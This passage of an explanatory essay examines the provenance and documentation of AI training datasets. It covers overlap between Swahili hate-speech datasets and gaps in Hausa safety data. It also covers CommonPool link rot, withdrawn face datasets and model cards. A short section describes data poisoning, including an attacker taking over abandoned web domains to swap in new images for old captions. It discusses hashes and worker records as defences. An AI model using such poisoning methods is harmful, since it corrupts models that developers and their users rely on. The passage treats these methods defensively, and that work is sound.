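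Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) traced an overlap between two derived datasets in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. A Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled items on political hate speech merges three earlier collections. AfriHate, another hate speech dataset, relabels material from the same three. A developer who trained a model on one and tested it on the other could be testing it on tweets it had already seen. The researchers could trace the overlap only because the datasets' creators had cited their sources.

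If a training dataset includes text written by another model, and that model was trained on the test questions, the text could repeat them in slightly different words. A search for exact matches would miss these copies. The developer would need to know which model wrote the text and what that model's training data contained.

### Tracing tampered data

An attacker can alter training examples so that a model learns something false or harmful. To find the altered examples, a developer needs to know what each file looked like when the creators collected it and who has changed it since.

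Anyone who downloads CommonPool gets the pictures from the original websites, which may have changed. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, and about 1.5 million led to websites with no available images. An attacker who took over an abandoned web address could supply a new picture to go with an old caption. The researchers did not look for such attacks, so the risk is hypothetical.

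A hash, a short code computed from a file, offers some protection. CommonPool's table includes one for each image. If the hash of a newly downloaded image doesn't match, the file has probably changed, though the website may only have compressed it. A hash made at release can't reveal earlier tampering.

Tracing tampering by a data worker requires a different record, one that shows which worker produced each item. Suppose the university group with 10,000 voice clips discovers that one of its five freelancers deliberately typed false transcripts. If each transcript has a worker number, the group can recheck only that person's share, perhaps 2,000 clips. Without the numbers, it would have to recheck all 10,000. The same record helps with honest mistakes, including those that set off the data cascades Sambasivan and colleagues described. The record doesn't have to include the worker's name.

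### Does the safety data cover Hausa?

AI companies often cite tests in many languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who don't speak English. Onuoha and colleagues examined the data behind such claims in Hausa, Swahili and French, using 20 datasets about harmful content or attempts to make models produce it. For each language in a dataset, they filled in 31 fields and checked the answers against the methods section of the dataset's paper, the dataset page and, where possible, the files.

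The descriptions of two datasets implied that native speakers had written the material, but the methods sections contradicted this. TukaBench wrote its prompts in English, translated them with software, and then had native speakers correct the translations. In UbuntuGuard, experts wrote only the English source material. Both papers gave the correct information, so a completeness score would have counted it as present, but the short description would still have misled a developer who read nothing else.

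UbuntuGuard also processed Hausa and Swahili in the same way, so the two languages can be compared. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 for translation quality. The Hausa ones scored 66.37, below the minimum of 70 that UbuntuGuard had set, but it released them anyway. Reporting one result for the whole collection would hide the low Hausa score.

Some of the gaps were in the data itself, so better documentation would have helped developers spot them but would not have filled them. The researchers found no Hausa data labelled as self-harm, whether original or translated. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but its makers had released only 300.

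The makers of a dataset originally meant for studying sentiment deleted offensive content while gathering it, and other researchers later used the dataset as safety data. The deletion is not visible in the data, so someone who had only the files and didn't know how they were sourced would see few offensive posts and might conclude that such posts were rare.

These findings have limits. A single person rated the gaps for each language in each dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how reliable the ratings were, although they criticise other datasets for the same omission. They may also have missed datasets that few people cite. Of the six kinds of gap they studied, only two grew steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa.

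In the audit's small test of 14 prompts per language, models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and about 40% in Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues don't claim that poor data caused the difference. They note that companies may have invested little in the data because nobody had yet shown them the weakness.

### A removal request

Suppose a graphic designer in Oregon posted her CV on a slide-sharing website in 2015. In 2025 she learns that CommonPool includes a link to a copy on another site, and she wants it removed everywhere. The table shows the records she would need and what Hong and colleagues and other researchers found about them.

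| What she has to find | Record she needs | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Her entry in CommonPool | A search by name, image or web address | An opt-out tool linked to Hugging Face, if she knows to use it; the caption may not include her name |
| Other copies of the CV | An image fingerprint to compare with every entry | Each link identifies one copy, and 20 of the 168 CVs in the audit appeared on more than one image site |
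| People who downloaded the dataset | A list of recipients | A public count of 2.2 million downloads for the DataComp datasets |
| Derived datasets | A list of parent datasets for each one | Scattered or missing records |
| Models trained on any of these | The training datasets and versions for each model | 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets |
| The effect of her CV on a model | A reliable way to remove it | No settled method short of training again without it |

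Once a person finds her entry in CommonPool, the curators can delete it from the official table, which keeps it out of future downloads. She can't contact the people who already have the table, because there is no public list of them. If she gets the website to delete the picture, later users won't be able to download it, but the caption and the dead link will stay in every old copy of the table.

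European and Californian privacy laws give people the right to have personal data deleted in some circumstances, but someone whose CV is in an image dataset would have to send a separate request to every company that had used the dataset. Each company would then have to find one CV among billions of images.

A permanent number for each item would make removal easier. If the university group gave each voice clip a number and everyone who made a derived dataset kept the numbers, the group could publish a list of withdrawn ones. Other developers could then delete the matching clips without learning the speakers' names. But this would work only if developers checked the list. It would do little for the 162 people whose voices came from public videos, unless the group told them that their voices were in the dataset.

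### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing an entire dataset doesn't end its use either. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited one of three image or video datasets of people, or something made from them. The creators of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism of how they collected the data and how others used it.

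The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited each withdrawn dataset. Among those from 2020 alone, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derivatives of each. If the sample was representative, the totals for that year would be roughly 270 and 365. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list.

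People could still download MS-Celeb-1M from two file-sharing and archive sites. They could also download five derived datasets containing its images, and models trained on it from 20 GitHub repositories. Only three of the 21 repositories the researchers had originally found kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research. Others later found similar licence errors on a much larger scale.

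The withdrawal also removed documentation. MS-Celeb-1M's official website was left with only filler text, and its licence was no longer officially available. Microsoft told a journalist it had taken the dataset down because "the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no ethical reason to stop using it. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Someone who found a copy in 2020 might not have known that the creators had withdrawn it.

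Peng and colleagues recommend that creators keep a clear notice online after withdrawing a dataset, and that conferences make authors check for such notices. In *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan suggests a similar role for a proposed US public repository. A notice can't stop someone determined to use the data, but that person can no longer use ignorance of the withdrawal as an excuse.

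No comparable count exists for LAION-5B, so it is unclear how many people still use the withdrawn version. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same web archive. A link that LAION deletes may therefore remain in CommonPool, even if nobody copied it there.

### Paying and crediting contributors

To pay someone for an image, a developer has to know who owns it, how to reach them and whether a model used it. A web address often doesn't reveal the owner. Of the 168 CVs that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 107 came from image servers belonging to Bing or Pinterest. The person in a photograph, the photographer, the uploader and the website's owner can all be different people, and each could have a different claim.

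CommonPool's Creative Commons licence covers the table of links but not the images. Some image files name the photographer or the camera's owner, but the same metadata can include where the picture was taken. In a check of 5,000 images tagged with location data, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name. Publishing this information so that photographers could claim payment could also reveal where they live.

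Data workers are easier to credit because whoever paid them probably has a record of it. A dataset's publisher could thank them by name if they agreed, or name the company that employed them. Paying them a share of later income would require a lasting record linking each worker to their labels, which few publishers appear to keep.

### Who becomes responsible after disclosure?

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can't hold anyone responsible until they know who did what. For example, the Stanford researchers could connect abuse images in LAION-5B to particular models only because the dataset's links were public and several developers had disclosed that they trained on it.

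But disclosure can also shift the burden to people with less power to act. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that the website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". CommonPool's curators said the dataset was for academic research, but released the table under a licence that permits commercial use. In both cases the creators were open about the data but left users or the people in it to prevent harm.

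Disclosure can also expose people whose pictures are in a dataset. LAION-5B recommended a search tool so that people could find their own pictures, but a stalker could use it just as easily. Small groups of data workers face a similar risk. UbuntuGuard had one native speaker check the sample for each language, and a profile with that person's age, gender and home town could identify them to anyone in the field. A publisher could give such details to an auditor and print only a general description.

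Open developers may also be worse off for letting others inspect their data. LAION's dataset was offline for about eight months after the Stanford search, while companies that had secretly scraped similar websites faced no such search. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could encourage developers to disclose less for fear of legal trouble. The European Union and California require data summaries for closed models too, which reduces the imbalance, but the summaries are too general for anyone to repeat the Stanford search. Requiring every developer to check images against known abuse material before training would treat open and closed developers alike.

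*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case against relying on documentation. A model card describes a model in the way a dataset card describes a dataset, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and adapt. The researchers examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. Popular models did not have more detailed documentation than others, so demand from users doesn't seem to improve it.

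Developers often train a new model on text or feedback from an older one, but Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. This leaves a provenance gap like the one in datasets, so a company that adapts the new model can't tell whether that model's safety behaviour or faults came from the older one.

Their main argument is that even a complete card can only inform people, and can't forbid a use or settle who is responsible for harm. They therefore propose a standard policy on acceptable use, a licence that makes the policy binding, and a safety card that covers the model's origins. Of the models, 61.4% have permissive licences, many of which grant such broad rights that a separate policy may have no legal force.

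Their proposal would clarify who has promised what, but enforcement would still be difficult. They concede that developers of open-weight models usually can't see what others do with them. Peng and colleagues had already found developers ignoring restrictions on datasets, partly because it is hard to prove which data went into a finished model. A stricter licence would be hard to enforce for the same reason, unless developers also had to keep records of their training data and show them to someone.

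Some US privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues want regulators to require any company that relies on this exemption to document four things: the source of the data, why it counts as public, how the company confirmed that the person meant to share it, and whether the website allowed scraping. The company would then have to justify its use of the data, instead of leaving the person to discover that use and object. A company that had scraped billions of images could probably name its sources, but it would struggle to explain how it had confirmed that each person meant to share them.
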